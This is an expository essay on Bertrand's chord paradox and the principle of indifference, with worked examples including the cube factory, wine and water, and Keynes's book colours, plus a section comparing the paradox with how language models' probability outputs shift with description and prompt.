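# Bertrand's Paradox, the Principle of Indifference and Language Model Probabilities That Depend on the Description

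## Indifference, parameters and where a model's probability comes from

The principle of indifference assigns equal probability to possibilities that one has no reason to distinguish. Bertrand's paradox, which the French mathematician Joseph Bertrand published in 1888, is the best-known objection to it. Bertrand asked how probable it is that a chord drawn at random in a circle is shorter than a certain length, and the principle gave three different answers for three ways of describing the chord. The general problem is which description should set the starting probability when the same question can be put in several equivalent ways. Philosophers and statisticians have argued over this for more than a century. The problem now also arises with large language models, programs trained to continue text, which will return a probability for almost any question, even when the prompt offers no evidence.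 Those probabilities can shift with the wording, and we need some vocabulary to tell whether a shift is an example of Bertrand's problem or of a different one.

A credence is a degree of belief, expressed as a number from 0 to 1. The six faces of an ordinary die give a partition, meaning a list of outcomes of which exactly one must be true, and someone with no reason to favour any face would have a credence of 1/6 in each. Credences are coherent when they agree with the axioms of probability. *Indifference*, van Fraassen's (1989) chapter on symmetry arguments about probability, gives two axioms that suffice for finite cases. The first is that a contradiction gets 0, a logical truth gets 1, and everything else lies between them. The second is that P(A) + P(B) = P(A or B) + P(A and B) for any two propositions. Together they imply that the credences over a partition sum to 1, and that an event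 gets the same credence however it is described.

Coherence is a weak constraint. A credence of 0.9 that the die will show six, with 0.02 for each other face, is coherent. We can use the axioms to derive some probabilities from others, but the first ones have to come from somewhere else because, as Shackel writes in *Bertrand’s Paradox and the Principle of Indifference*, "we can't get numerical probabilities out of nothing".

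### The principle and its job

In 1713, Jacob Bernoulli held that every ball in an urn was equally likely to come out because he saw no reason why one should emerge more readily than another. A century later, Laplace defined probability as the ratio of favourable cases to all cases, provided that we are equally uncertain about each case. Both passages appear in translation in *The Principle of Indifference*, a short history of the rule. Keynes (1921) gave the rule its modern name and standard wording in *A Treatise on Probability*. In his version, if we know of no reason for asserting one of several alternatives rather than another, then, relative to that knowledge, "the assertions of each of these alternatives have an equal probability". Because this equality is relative to what we know, the principle concerns what someone should believe on given information and does not imply that the alternatives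 will occur equally often.

We hardly need the principle of indifference for a well-made die, because the symmetry of the cube and the mechanics of a vigorous throw give a positive ground for equal probabilities. Norton, in *Problems for Probability*, describes the principle as what remains when we take the phrase "no reason to favor one over the other" out of such cases and use it by itself. The principle then applies to questions that involve no randomising device, such as whether there is life on a newly discovered planet. Its purpose is to supply probabilities where information is missing, and it could not do this if someone first had to say which possibilities were equally probable.

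In the 1730s Daniel Bernoulli used the principle of indifference to argue that the planets' orbits could not lie so nearly in one plane by chance. As van Fraassen recounts, all six known planets kept within 7.5 degrees of the plane of the sun's equator, and the tilt could have been anything up to 90 degrees. Bernoulli therefore gave each planet a probability of 1/12 of lying that close, and multiplied the six probabilities to get about 3 in 10 million. But nothing in the problem justified treating equal ranges of tilt as equally probable. If he had spread the probability evenly over the directions in which an orbit's axis can point, each planet's probability would have been about 1 in 117. That would have strengthened his conclusion, but his number depended on his choice to spread the probability evenly over angles of tilt.

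### Uniform on what?

Bernoulli's tilt is a continuous quantity, so it can't be treated in the same way as a die roll. Suppose we know only that a number x lies between 2 and 4. It has infinitely many possible values, and equal positive probabilities for all of them would add up to more than 1. The usual remedy is to assign probabilities to intervals, so that equally long intervals are equally likely. This gives a uniform prior, which is a starting distribution that assigns equal probability to equal intervals of a chosen parameter. A parameter is any quantity used to describe the possibilities. Here the uniform prior has a constant density of 1/2 between 2 and 4, where a density is a curve whose area over an interval gives that interval's probability. The probability that x is below 3 is then 1/2.

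Shackel points out that applying indifference to a continuum requires a measure, which determines which sets of possibilities are the same size. Given a measure, the principle gives sets of the same size the same probability, and the probability of any set is its size divided by the size of the whole. For x, the measure was ordinary length along the number line. The principle did not supply that measure, though length seems so obvious that using it hardly looks like a choice.

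The choice shows up as soon as one changes parameter. Let y = x². As x runs from 2 to 4, y runs from 4 to 16, and since either number fixes the other, y carries exactly the same information. Describing the possibilities by y instead of x is a reparameterisation. To see what it does to a density, take a thin slice of x-values of width dx, which holds probability p(x)dx. The same cases, described by a new parameter y = g(x), fill a slice whose width is dx times the slope of g at that point. The probability in the slice has not changed, only its width has, and so:

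density of y = density of x ÷ |slope of g at x|

This change-of-variables rule holds wherever g is smooth and one-to-one and its slope is never zero. For y = x² the slope is 2x, so the density of y is (1/2) ÷ 2x, or 1/(4√y). Although the density of x is uniform, the density of y falls from 1/8 at the bottom of its range to 1/16 at the top.

If we start from the uniform prior on x and use the rule to convert it to a distribution over y, the probability that y is below 9 is 1/2, because y is below 9 exactly when x is below 3. But someone who has only heard about y would apply the principle directly to y. The range from 4 to 16 has length 12 and the part below 9 has length 5, so indifference over y gives 5/12, or about 0.42. The same event now has two probabilities, and both follow from the principle in the same way.

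Keynes stated the conflict in general form. Let x lie between a and b, and let f(x) increase with x. Indifference over x makes the probability that x falls between c and d equal to (d − c)/(b − a). Indifference over f(x) makes it (f(d) − f(c))/(f(b) − f(a)). The two fractions are equal for every c and d only if the graph of f is a straight line. Converting x from inches to feet or moving the zero point of its scale therefore leaves the probability unchanged, but taking its square, reciprocal or logarithm can change it.

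Switching between two natural scales can cause the same problem as squaring x. Norton uses the example of coloured light, which physicists describe equally well by wavelength or by frequency, each being proportional to the reciprocal of the other. The bands from 400 to 500 and from 600 to 700 nanometres are equally wide in wavelength. In frequency, the first spans 150 terahertz and the second about 70, so indifference over frequency makes the first band more than twice as probable as the second. Keynes explained such cases by noting that measurement matches an ordered series of qualities with an ordered series of numbers, and that the order may be real while the spacing is a convention. Physicists can work with conventional spacing because they can convert between scales, but a uniform prior assigns probability according to the spacing itself.

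### The same problem must get the same solution

We can't simply accept the two answers as answers to two questions, because the different descriptions seem to pose only one question. Van Fraassen bases his whole treatment on the symmetry requirement that problems that are essentially the same must receive the same solution. If that holds for two similar problems, it must hold all the more for a single situation described by different parameters.

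The requirement can simplify a calculation. In one puzzle he discusses, a storm has hit five bridges linking a river's banks and islands, and each bridge has an independent 50 per cent chance of having washed away. A traveller wants to cross the river, while a boatman coming downstream needs enough bridges to be gone for his boat to pass. The layout of the bridges looks the same from both points of view, with broken and whole exchanged, so the two must have equal chances of success. The boat gets through exactly when the traveller cannot cross, so their chances sum to 1 and each is 1/2. This argument gives the answer without listing the 32 combinations of broken and whole bridges.

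The puzzle came with its starting probabilities, but the principle of indifference is supposed to produce those too, by appeal to the same idea of symmetry. In doing so, it breaks the requirement that was meant to justify it. The number between 2 and 4 and its square pose one problem, but the principle gives 1/2 when applied to the number and 5/12 when applied to its square. Bertrand's chords and van Fraassen's own example, a factory that makes cubes of unknown size, have the same structure. A defender can still dispute the word "essentially". If we learn that somebody picked the number by first picking its square, that is new information and justifies a new answer. But the defender must also justify changing the answer when only the description has changed.

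### Three readings of a model's probability

Before we can put that question to a language model, we need to know which number to look at. A model works on tokens, which are words, parts of words and punctuation marks. Keeling and Street (2024) explain in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models* that the network takes a sequence of tokens and returns a number for every token in its vocabulary. The numbers lie between 0 and 1, sum to 1, and estimate how likely each token is to come next. The program then picks a token at random, weighted by these numbers, adds it to the sequence, and repeats the process. So the probabilities the model directly produces are about text. Getting a probability that some claim is true takes a further step, which researchers take in three ways. Keeling and Street illustrate these with the question of who directed the film *Fight Club*.

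- Token probability is the probability that the model gives to the next piece of text. Prompt it with the claim that David Fincher directed the film, ask for true or false, and read off the number for "True".
- Stated confidence is a probability that the model writes out as its answer. Ask how confident it is that Fincher directed the film, and it may write "75%".
- Answer frequency comes from repetition. Ask who directed the film 100 times, and if Fincher's name comes back 95 times, read that as a confidence of about 95 per cent. *LLMs as Implicit Imputers* (2026) defines its sampling-based confidence in this way, as the share of the most frequent answer.

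*On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) includes a hybrid method. It stops the model just after it writes "0." at the start of a confidence figure, takes the token probabilities of the ten possible next digits, and averages the confidence levels those digits stand for.

The readings often disagree. Answer frequency is the most misleading, because it mixes how probable an answer seems to the model with how the model chooses what to write. A model that always gives its best guess will show a frequency near 100 per cent even when that guess is only slightly more probable than the alternatives. In *Failure to Mix*, Yang and Zhang (2025) asked models to output "1" with a probability of 49 per cent and "0" otherwise, and got "0" almost every time. In a more realistic task, a fragment of genetic sequence matched two genes equally well, and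 the counts so far implied a 40 per cent chance for gene A. All five models tested worked out the 40 per cent in their reasoning, then almost never answered "A". The weakness is general, at least in models of that generation. In *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players*, Zhao, Du and Wang (2026) made 1,000 separate requests for a random draw from each of 15 distributions. Ten of their eleven models, which included GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, failed the statistical test on all 15.

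Token probabilities have a similar problem. Gu, De and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs*, told models to draw a digit from 0 to 9 uniformly and inspected the probabilities for the first token. OLMo3-7B-Think, a small open model trained to reason, put 69 per cent on the digit 3. Its base version, trained only to predict text, put between about 6 and 14 per cent on every digit. Models in the same study generally described the uniform target correctly when they reasoned about it, so the 69 per cent is poor evidence that the reasoning model believes 3 is more likely. Token probabilities also depend on the preceding text. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, held each answer fixed and changed only the text before it, using five small open models and four sets of questions. The average token probability of the answer was 0.149 after the bare question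 and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced it. Some of that gap may come from phrasing, since a chat model given only the question may be about to begin its reply with other words.

Stated confidence is also not just a restatement of the token probabilities. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026), token probabilities accounted for only 4.9 per cent of the variance in the confidence that a model stated in the same run. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026), Smolin and Wilder put 16 differently framed requests to each model about each of 500 cases in three fields (kidney disease screening, the party game Werewolf and the results of social science experiments) and inferred a single degree of belief for each case from the answers. For the best models, one stated probability had over 90 per cent of the inferred belief's power to predict the other answers,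 but for weak models it had much less. This makes stated confidence the most promising reading for a capable model, though the study tested only cases with plenty of evidence (a patient's data, a game transcript or a description of an experiment).

Keeling and Street doubt that any of these techniques tracks a credence, even if language models have credences. Much of the comparison with Bertrand doesn't depend on whether they are right, because two different probabilities for one event are incoherent whether or not a mind produced them, provided that both come from the same reading.

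The reading most relevant to indifference is default confidence, the probability that a model gives when the prompt contains little or no evidence on the question. *RBCorr* (2026) describes an existing way to measure it, which is to show a model a few worked yes-or-no examples, put "N/A" in place of the next question, and read the token probabilities of "yes" and "no". Any difference between the two probabilities cannot come from the missing question, although it may change with the order of the examples. The model still has everything it learned in training, so the difference does not come from ignorance in Keynes's sense and may reflect real information about how often such questions have the answer "yes".

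Another way is to state the ignorance in the prompt. In *LLM-Prior* (2025), the prompt stated that there was no information about a coin, and the model returned a uniform prior on p, the coin's chance of landing heads. The paper calls this the correct and standard choice, and many statisticians would agree. It is also a choice of parameter. The coin's chance of landing heads twice in a row is p², and a uniform prior on p gives a probability of 0.5 that p is below one half, but about 0.71 that p² is. Someone who had asked about pairs of tosses from the start, with just as little information, could have applied the principle to p² and assigned a probability of 0.5 to p² being below one half.

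## Bertrand's chord problem

Someone could object that nobody had any reason to square the number between 2 and 4. The chord problem is harder to dismiss, because a geometer would readily use any of its descriptions. A chord is a straight line joining two points on a circle. The problem is to find the probability that a random chord is longer than a side of an equilateral triangle whose corners lie on the circle. Bertrand first asked for the probability of a shorter chord, but he immediately worked out the probability of a longer one too. Later writers have followed him in considering the longer chord, as Shackel notes in *Brentano's Solution to Bertrand's Paradox* (2024).

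If the circle has radius R, each side of the triangle has length R√3, or about 1.73R, and lies R/2 from the centre.

### Three methods

The angle method fixes one end of the chord and places a corner of the triangle at the same point. The chord can make any angle between 0 and 180 degrees with the tangent, the line that just touches the circle at that point. The two sides of the triangle that meet there make angles of 60 and 120 degrees with the tangent, so the chord is longer than a side exactly when its angle is between 60 and 120 degrees. If equal ranges of angle are equally probable, the probability of a longer chord is 60/180, or 1/3.

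In the direction method, we fix the chord's direction and draw the diameter perpendicular to it. Every chord in that direction crosses this diameter at the chord's midpoint, and it is longer than a side of the triangle exactly when it crosses less than R/2 from the centre. Those crossing points make up half the diameter, so if equal lengths along the diameter are equally probable, the probability of a longer chord is 1/2.

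The midpoint method identifies each chord by its midpoint, since every point inside the circle except the centre is the midpoint of exactly one chord. The longer chords have their midpoints inside a smaller circle of radius R/2, which just fits inside the triangle. This smaller circle has a quarter of the original circle's area, so if equal areas are equally probable, the answer is 1/4.

We fixed an endpoint in the angle method and a direction in the direction method, but the circle looks the same from every endpoint and in every direction, so a proportion that holds for one of them holds for all. This answers a worry that the philosopher Franz Brentano raised in an unpublished manuscript of 1915, that the two methods seem to leave out most chords. Shackel compares the reasoning to seaside rock, a British stick of candy with one pattern running through its length, where the proportion of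 pink on any slice is the same as in the whole stick.

### One distance, three densities

We can compare the methods directly because a chord's length depends only on r, the distance from its midpoint to the centre. By Pythagoras, the length is 2√(R² − r²), which exceeds R√3 exactly when r is less than R/2. Each method gives a probability density for r, and its answer is the area under that density between 0 and R/2.

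The direction method makes the distance r uniform between 0 and R, with density 1/R. For the angle method, we need only angles β between 0 and 90 degrees, since the other half mirrors them. This range is π/2 radians long, so β has density 2/π. The distance is r = R cos β, whose slope has size R sin β, or √(R² − r²). Dividing 2/π by this slope, as the change-of-variables rule requires, gives r the density 2/(π√(R² − r²)). For the midpoint method, the probability that the midpoint lies within r of the centre is the ratio of two areas, r²/R², and differentiating it gives the density 2r/R².

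| Method | Density of r | Area from 0 to R/2 |
|---|---|---|
| Direction | 1/R | (1/R) × (R/2) = 1/2 |
| Angle | 2/(π√(R² − r²)) | (2/π) × arcsin(1/2) = 1/3 |
| Midpoint | 2r/R² | (R/2)²/R² = 1/4 |

The three methods also disagree when the chord is compared with a length other than the triangle's side. If we ask for the probability that the chord is longer than the radius, the condition becomes r < 0.87R, and the direction, angle and midpoint methods give 0.87, 0.67 and 0.75. The midpoint method now gives a higher probability than the angle method, though it gave the lowest answer to Bertrand's question.

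Cufaro Petroni (2018), in *Thou shalt not say "at random" in vain*, makes the same comparison with the full pairs of coordinates and shows that no two of the three pairs can be uniform at once. If we make equal areas equally probable and convert that distribution to the direction method's coordinates, we get 1/4 again. Once we fix a distribution, every description leads to the same answer. Cufaro Petroni concludes that the paradox is a warning about the careless use of "at random" and reveals no inconsistency in probability theory. That is correct, and anyone who picks one of the densities and keeps to it has coherent credences, but this leaves open which density to pick, which the principle of indifference was supposed to settle.

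A computer simulation can't determine it either, because the programmer must first decide which coordinates to draw uniformly. A physical experiment can give a definite result, but only for one way of producing chords. Shackel mentions birds flying over a round flower bed and gas molecules travelling from one part of a circular wall to another. These might well give different frequencies of longer chords, and we couldn't use either one to decide what to believe when we don't know how the chord was produced.

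Even Buffon's needle problem, the most successful use of the principle, has this weakness. Somebody drops a needle on a floor with parallel lines one needle-length apart. If the position of the needle's centre and its angle are uniformly distributed, the needle crosses a line with probability 2/π, or about 0.64, and experiments agree. Cufaro Petroni instead describes the needle by how far each end lies from a line, and a uniform distribution over those distances gives 1/2.

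Bertrand attributed the paradox to infinity, writing that to choose at random among infinitely many cases is "not a sufficient indication" (Shackel's translation). His explanation fits the earlier conflict between a number and its square, which needs a continuous range of values. With whole numbers, the conflict disappears. Half of the whole numbers from 1 to 100 are above 50, and squaring them gives a hundred equally probable squares, half of them above 2,500.

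*A Discretization of Bertrand's Paradox* (2026) presents versions in which each sample space is a finite set of actual chords, all equally probable. The paradox can persist in such finite cases. Joining the 60 minute marks on a clock face in every possible way gives 1,770 chords, of which 570, or about 32 per cent, are longer than the side of the triangle. Drawing ten evenly spaced parallel chords in each of 60 directions gives 600 chords, of which about half are longer. Each count is unambiguous only because we first decided which chords to include.

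### Every answer from 0 to 1

The problem has more than three answers. If we describe each chord by its direction and by r raised to some positive power q, and make the second quantity uniform, the probability of a longer chord is (1/2)^q. Setting q = 1 gives the direction method's answer, q = 2 gives the midpoint method's, and other powers give every other number strictly between 0 and 1. A defender of the principle might hope to exclude most of these answers as artificial, since nobody describes a chord by, for example, the tenth power of a distance.

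Swanson (2024), in *The Principles of Probability*, shows that one precise version of the principle excludes none of them. The book sets out a formal logic for uncertain reasoning in which the principle becomes a rule about names. Roughly, if exchanging names throughout a problem leaves its assumptions unchanged, it must also leave the probabilities unchanged. When the problem names only a disc, a triangle and a chord, there is nothing to exchange, so the rule imposes no restriction. Swanson takes "at random" to mean that the chord's location has some probability distribution. To express this, he adds names for regions of the disc, each defined relative to a reference point on the edge. The assumptions favour no reference point over another, so the probabilities must stay the same when we rotate all the named regions through the same angle.

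The theorem states that, for every p from 0 to 1, some assignment of probabilities satisfies the principle and makes p the probability of a longer chord. The construction starts with a distribution of midpoints that gives probability p to the inner circle of radius R/2 and gives no single point a positive probability. It then rotates the midpoint about the centre through a uniformly random angle. The resulting distribution is unchanged by any rotation, which is all the principle requires. The inner circle still has probability p because rotating a midpoint doesn't change its distance from the centre.

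Swanson thinks there is a paradox only for people who expected a unique answer. His principle avoids contradiction because it usually narrows the options without reducing them to one. But it is still open to description dependence, a change in probability when someone describes, divides or measures the same possibilities differently. If we know only that a number c lies between 0 and 1, the principle gives no information about c. If we then define d as 1 − c and add d to the language, c must have a distribution symmetric about 1/2. If we instead define d by a function that exchanges the numbers below 1/3 with those above it, the probability that c is below 1/3 must be 1/2. Swanson replies that the definition changes the problem, since there are now two unknown numbers and the assumptions no longer show which was the original. That is true within his system, but most people would introduce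 d as shorthand for something they already had.

### Shackel's reconstruction

Three different answers to one question seem to count against the principle of indifference, but they refute it only with further premises. Shackel's 2007 paper sets out the argument in steps, roughly as follows.

1. The question about the longer chord is a definite problem that requires a single answer.
2. The set of chords is a continuum with no natural measure, so to apply indifference to it we must borrow a measure from somewhere else.
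3. There are at least three ways to borrow one that make equally good geometric sense, and they give different probabilities.
4. So the question is a definite problem without a unique solution.
5. So the principle of indifference is not enough to solve it.
6. But the principle ought to be enough to solve every probability problem.
7. So the problem refutes the principle.

A collection of chords has no length or area of its own. Length applies to sets of numbers and area applies to sets of points in the plane, but each chord is itself a set of points, so a collection of chords is a set of sets. To give it a size, we borrow a measure by assigning each chord a number or a pair of numbers and using the length or area of the resulting set. The angle method assigns each chord an endpoint and an angle, while the midpoint method assigns it the two coordinates of its midpoint.

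Each assignment produces a valid measure, and nothing about the chords themselves favours one over another. Pairing chords with points one to one gives us no reason to prefer a measure, because we can pair the points of a short line with those of a long one in the same way. Shackel therefore separates ways of referring to chords from ways of measuring them. The coordinates of a midpoint are a good way to identify a chord, but we need a further argument to show that equal areas of midpoints should be equally probable.

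The set of chords may have a natural measure that nobody has found, or that nobody could find. The principle would then give a unique answer that we couldn't work out. Shackel grants this possibility, but notes that most philosophers who want the principle want it to guide rational degrees of belief, and a measure that nobody knows could not do that.

Bertrand concluded that his question was ill-posed, and Shackel distinguishes two senses of the term. A definite problem is ill-posed if it has no unique solution. For instance, the equations x + y = 2 and 2x + 2y = 4 have infinitely many solutions, and asking the problem more carefully wouldn't change that. A question can also be ill-posed because its words don't settle which problem it raises. "How do I get to the bank?" is ambiguous in this way if the context doesn't show whether the speaker means a riverside or a financial institution, and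 we can repair it by asking which one. Only a definite problem without a unique solution counts against the principle of indifference. If Bertrand's words are merely ambiguous, the principle only has to give an answer to each of the clear questions they might express.

A defender of the principle can therefore respond in two ways. Shackel calls the first the Distinction strategy, which is to deny that Bertrand posed a single definite problem and to separate the problems he treated as one. He calls the second the Well-posing strategy, which is to accept that there is one problem and show that it has only one answer. The physicist E. T. Jaynes used the second strategy in 1973, arguing that the problem's symmetries determine the answer, 1/2.

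### One question or several

Louis Marinoff's *A Resolution of Bertrand's Paradox* (1994) is the classic example of the Distinction strategy. Shackel reports that Marinoff complained that Bertrand never specified a procedure for producing the chord. The procedure might start on the circumference, outside the circle or inside it. Marinoff distinguished seven questions, allowed that there might be infinitely many, and held that the principle of indifference answers each of them consistently.

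A spinner shows how much the procedure matters. If every angle is equally probable and we ignore the spins whose line misses the circle, the proportion of spins that give a chord longer than the side of the inscribed equilateral triangle depends on the pivot's distance from the centre. With the pivot on the circumference, the proportion is 1/3, as in the angle method. It rises to about 48 per cent when the pivot is 2R from the centre, and as the pivot moves further away it approaches 1/2, which was Marinoff's answer for procedures outside the circle. With the pivot less than R/2 from the centre, every spin gives a longer chord. These results don't contradict one another, because they concern different set-ups.

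Bertrand's comments fit this reading fairly well. In a passage that Cufaro Petroni quotes in French, Bertrand wrote that one cannot assign such probabilities without making the question more precise.

In *Indifference*, however, van Fraassen objects that this answer abandons the principle it was meant to protect. If the problem came with instructions about which parameter to treat as uniform, "no such Principle would be needed". Shackel observes that Marinoff quoted the passage just before this objection with approval but did not respond to the objection.

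Shackel suggests one on his behalf, that giving a specified parameter a uniform distribution already applies the principle. This is a fair point, but we don't need the principle for the spinner any more than we do for a well-made die. *Invariant universal averages and Bertrand's paradox* (2026), a response to Shackel's later book on the subject, makes a related point. Even after we have specified what is to be randomised, we still face what the paper calls the hard problem of giving "at random" a precise meaning when we know nothing about how the randomising happens.

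Shackel himself objects that Bertrand's question makes sense without a specified procedure. He compares it with "What is the weight of Fred?" If the speaker refuses to say which Fred, we can reject the question, because there is no such thing as Fred in general. But he argues that there is such a thing as random choice in general, and that Bertrand can ask about it. If we don't know which procedure produced the chord, we are ignorant of one more thing, and the principle of indifference was supposed to handle ignorance. The principle even seems to require us to spread our credence evenly over the procedures. Shackel calls this step meta-indifference and thinks it brings the paradox back.

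He also returns to the bank example, arguing that once we know the speaker wants the riverside, the existence of several routes doesn't turn the question into several questions. This comparison is weaker than the rest of his case, because the routes all lead to the same riverside but the procedures give different numbers, as we would expect if they answered different questions. Shackel concedes at one stage that the matter is "finely balanced", although his paper concludes that the Distinction strategy is refuted.

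The main question is whether someone who knows nothing about the procedure should still have a definite credence in a longer chord. Marinoff can tell such a person to have a credence of 1/3 if the chord came from a spinner on the circumference, and a different credence if it came from a spinner further out. That advice is consistent and often sufficient, but it gives no definite credence to someone who has to bet without knowing how the chord was drawn. Anyone who thinks the principle should supply one in that case has to side with Shackel.

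### The dispute over the midpoint answer

A less ambitious response is to rule out some of the answers, and Shackel argues that we can rule out 1/4. Every diameter has its midpoint at the centre, so the midpoint method represents infinitely many chords by one point. A point has no area, so the method gives the whole set of diameters probability zero. Probability zero is appropriate for some infinite sets because they are sparse, as the fractions are among the real numbers. Shackel argues that the diameters are not sparse in the relevant sense, because together they cover the whole disc.

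This argument applies equally to the direction and angle methods. A chord is a diameter only if r is exactly 0, and under any density a single value of r has probability zero, so those methods also give the set of diameters probability zero. Of the three, only the midpoint method fails to distinguish one diameter from another, which is a much smaller fault.

Drory (2015), in *Failure and Uses of Jaynes' Principle of Transformation Groups*, removes that fault by asking about a random chord that is not a diameter. Every remaining midpoint then belongs to exactly one chord, and all three methods select from the same set. Removing one point from a disc, or one angle from a range, doesn't change any area or length, so the answers are still 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4. Drory adds in a footnote that Bertrand's original question was about the shorter chords, none of which is a diameter. The midpoint method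 gives 3/4 for that question, and subtracting from 1 gives 1/4 for the longer chords.

In any case, dropping 1/4 would not have saved the principle, because 1/3 and 1/2 already contradict each other.

Brentano had concluded instead that 1/4 was the only correct answer. He argued that every point inside the circle except the centre is the midpoint of just one chord, and that the direction method needed a correction. The shorter chords cross the diameter on average three quarters of the way out along the radius, and the longer ones a quarter of the way out, so when the diameter turns about the centre, the midpoints of the shorter chords travel three times as far. Brentano concluded that the shorter chords should count three times as much, which changes the odds of a longer chord from 1:1 to 1:3, a probability of 1/4.

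When Shackel applies the same correction to the angle method, the odds change from 1:2 to 1:6, which gives a probability of 1/7 instead of 1/4. Brentano used a smaller correction for the angle method, which did give 1/4, but he didn't explain where it came from. Without an explanation, his attempt to reconcile the existing answers produces a new one, 1/7.

### Shackel's later position

Shackel has since changed his mind about what the paradox proves. His 2007 paper concluded that the paradox "continues to stand in refutation of the general principle of indifference". In the article on Brentano, he calls the principle a necessary truth. He argues that if we have no epistemic reason to distinguish events, it makes no sense for them to have different epistemic probabilities. He takes the paradox to be the clash between this truth and the contradiction Bertrand derived. His 2024 book, which has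 the same title as the 2007 paper, keeps the principle but restricts where it applies. According to its abstract, Shackel derives the restriction from a more general epistemic principle and regards the result as a solution in the spirit of Bertrand's.

Other parts of his view have changed less. He still excludes the midpoint answer, and he reports that the book makes the angle and direction methods fully rigorous, so the conflict between 1/3 and 1/2 doesn't come from imprecise geometry. But the paper's claim that there are only two ways to resolve the paradox is gone from the book, which has a chapter on Shackel's "Four Kinds of Solution".

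Restricting the principle means giving up one of the seven steps, the premise that it ought to solve every probability problem. The principle then survives much as Swanson's version does, by leaving some questions unanswered. Shackel describes his restriction as principled, and it has to be, because a defender who simply withdrew the principle wherever two descriptions disagreed would avoid every counterexample but could never use it on a new problem without first checking all the other ways of describing that problem.

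## The cube factory, wine and water, and finite partitions

Much of the argument about Bertrand's chords is over what it means to draw one at random. Van Fraassen's best-known example, in *Indifference*, avoids that argument. A factory makes iron cubes with edges of up to 2 cm, and we know nothing else about the cubes. Van Fraassen asks for the probability that a cube has an edge of less than 1 cm.

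### Three measurements of one cube

If equal ranges of edge length are equally probable, the probability of an edge below 1 cm is 1/2, since half of the range from 0 to 2 cm lies below 1 cm. The same cubes have a face area below 1 square centimetre. Face area can be anything up to 4 square centimetres, so a uniform prior on face area gives 1/4. These cubes also have a volume below 1 cubic centimetre. Volume can be anything up to 8 cubic centimetres, so a uniform prior on volume gives 1/8.

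In general, if the nth power of the edge is uniform, the probability is (1/2)ⁿ. Quantities that grow with the same power of the edge give the same answer. The diagonal of a face is proportional to the edge and gives 1/2, while a cube's weight is proportional to its volume and gives 1/8. Someone who thinks of measuring the cubes with a ruler will therefore disagree with someone who thinks of weighing them, even if both know the density of iron and could convert between the two measurements. The median edge is 1 cm under a uniform prior on the edge, but about 1.59 cm under a uniform prior on volume.

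The same formula came up for the chords, but there we had to raise a distance to an arbitrary power to get most of the answers. For a cube, raising the side length to the powers 1, 2 and 3 gives the side length, face area and volume, and a customer might order by any of these.

The cubes are a cleaner case than the chords in other ways too. Edge length, face area and volume each determine the size of a cube, whereas a midpoint doesn't always determine a chord, since all the diameters of a circle share one. The question also doesn't mention choosing at random, so it is hard to object, as Marinoff did about the chords, that it leaves out the procedure. It concerns a cube that the factory has made, and "the edge is below 1 cm", "a face is below 1 square centimetre" and "the volume is below 1 cubic centimetre" are true of exactly the same cubes. Learning that the factory casts its cubes from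 varying amounts of molten iron would give us a reason to think about volume, but the principle was supposed to give an answer without such information.

Accepting two of the answers at once is incoherent and can lead to a guaranteed loss. Suppose someone thinks 50p is a fair price for a ticket that pays £1 if the edge is below 1 cm, and 12.5p is a fair price for a ticket that pays £1 if the volume is below 1 cubic centimetre. A bookmaker can sell this person the edge ticket for 50p and buy the volume ticket from them for 12.5p. Both tickets pay out in the same cases, so the payouts cancel and the person loses 37.5p whatever the size of the cube.

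### Wine and water

The mathematician Richard von Mises posed a puzzle that involves no powers. A defender of the principle therefore can't answer it as they might answer the cube factory, by treating the edge as the basic quantity because area and volume are only powers of it. In van Fraassen's version, a glass holds 10 cc of wine and water mixed, with at least 1 cc of each. What is the probability that at least 5 cc is water?

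The fraction of water in the glass lies between 0.1 and 0.9. If it is uniformly distributed over that range, the probability that it is at least 0.5 is 0.4 ÷ 0.8, or 0.5.

We could equally describe the mixture by the ratio of wine to water, which lies between 1/9 and 9. There is at least 5 cc of water exactly when this ratio is no more than 1. If the ratio is uniform, the probability is (1 − 1/9) ÷ (9 − 1/9), which is 0.1. The probability is low because mixtures with more water than wine have ratios between 1/9 and 1, while those with more wine cover the much wider range from 1 to 9. If we instead make the ratio of water to wine uniform, the mixtures with more water cover the wider range, and the probability is 0.9.

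Requiring at least 1 cc of each liquid keeps both ratios bounded. Without this minimum, the ratio of wine to water could be arbitrarily large, and no uniform prior exists over an infinite range.

The symmetry between wine and water settles von Mises's question in favor of 0.5 but leaves most other questions about the glass open. Nothing in the puzzle distinguishes the two liquids, and swapping them turns a uniform prior on one ratio into a uniform prior on the other, while a uniform prior on the fraction stays the same. This is a good reason to reject 0.1 and 0.9, but it doesn't establish that the fraction is uniform. An even mixture of the two ratio distributions is also unchanged by the swap and also gives 0.5. The probability that the glass contains between 2.5 and 7.5 cc of water, however, is 0.5 ÷ 0.8, or about 0.63, with a uniform fraction and 0.3 with the even mixture.

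To go further, a defender has to add something, such as an argument that amounts of liquid are more basic than ratios between them, or information that the puzzle doesn't contain. *A Maximum Entropy Resolution to the Wine/Water Paradox* (2023) does the latter, using Benford's law, a statistical regularity in the digits of many real data sets.

An older example, which Johannes von Kries published in 1886 and Keynes reused in *A Treatise on Probability*, needs only a quantity and its reciprocal. A substance's specific volume is its volume per unit mass, and its density is its mass per unit volume, so each is the reciprocal of the other. Suppose we know only that the specific volume is between 1 and 3. Indifference over specific volume gives a probability of 1/2 that it is below 2. The density must lie between 1/3 and 1, and indifference over density gives a probability of 1/2 that it is above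 2/3, which means that the specific volume is below 1.5. If we accepted both results, the range from 1.5 to 2 would have zero probability, although it is a quarter of the range of specific volumes. A log-uniform prior, which gives equal probability to equal ratios, would remove this particular conflict, but indifference over either quantity does not produce that prior.

### Books and coins

Squaring whole numbers caused no conflict because it kept every possibility separate, but finite cases can still produce conflicting probabilities if we group the possibilities differently.

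Keynes imagined having no evidence about the colour of a book. It is either red or not red, so the principle seems to give "this book is red" a probability of 1/2. The same reasoning gives 1/2 to "this book is black" and to "this book is blue". These possibilities are mutually exclusive, since no book can be wholly two colours, but their probabilities add up to 3/2. We can avoid this by using the partition red, blue, black or other, but then the probability of red falls to 1/4.

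Keynes was attacking a position that the economist and logician W. S. Jevons had held. Jevons had assigned 1/2 to the statement "A Platythliptic Coefficient is positive", arguing that no other value was reasonable. Keynes asked whether Jevons would also have assigned 1/2 to the statement that such a coefficient is a perfect cube.

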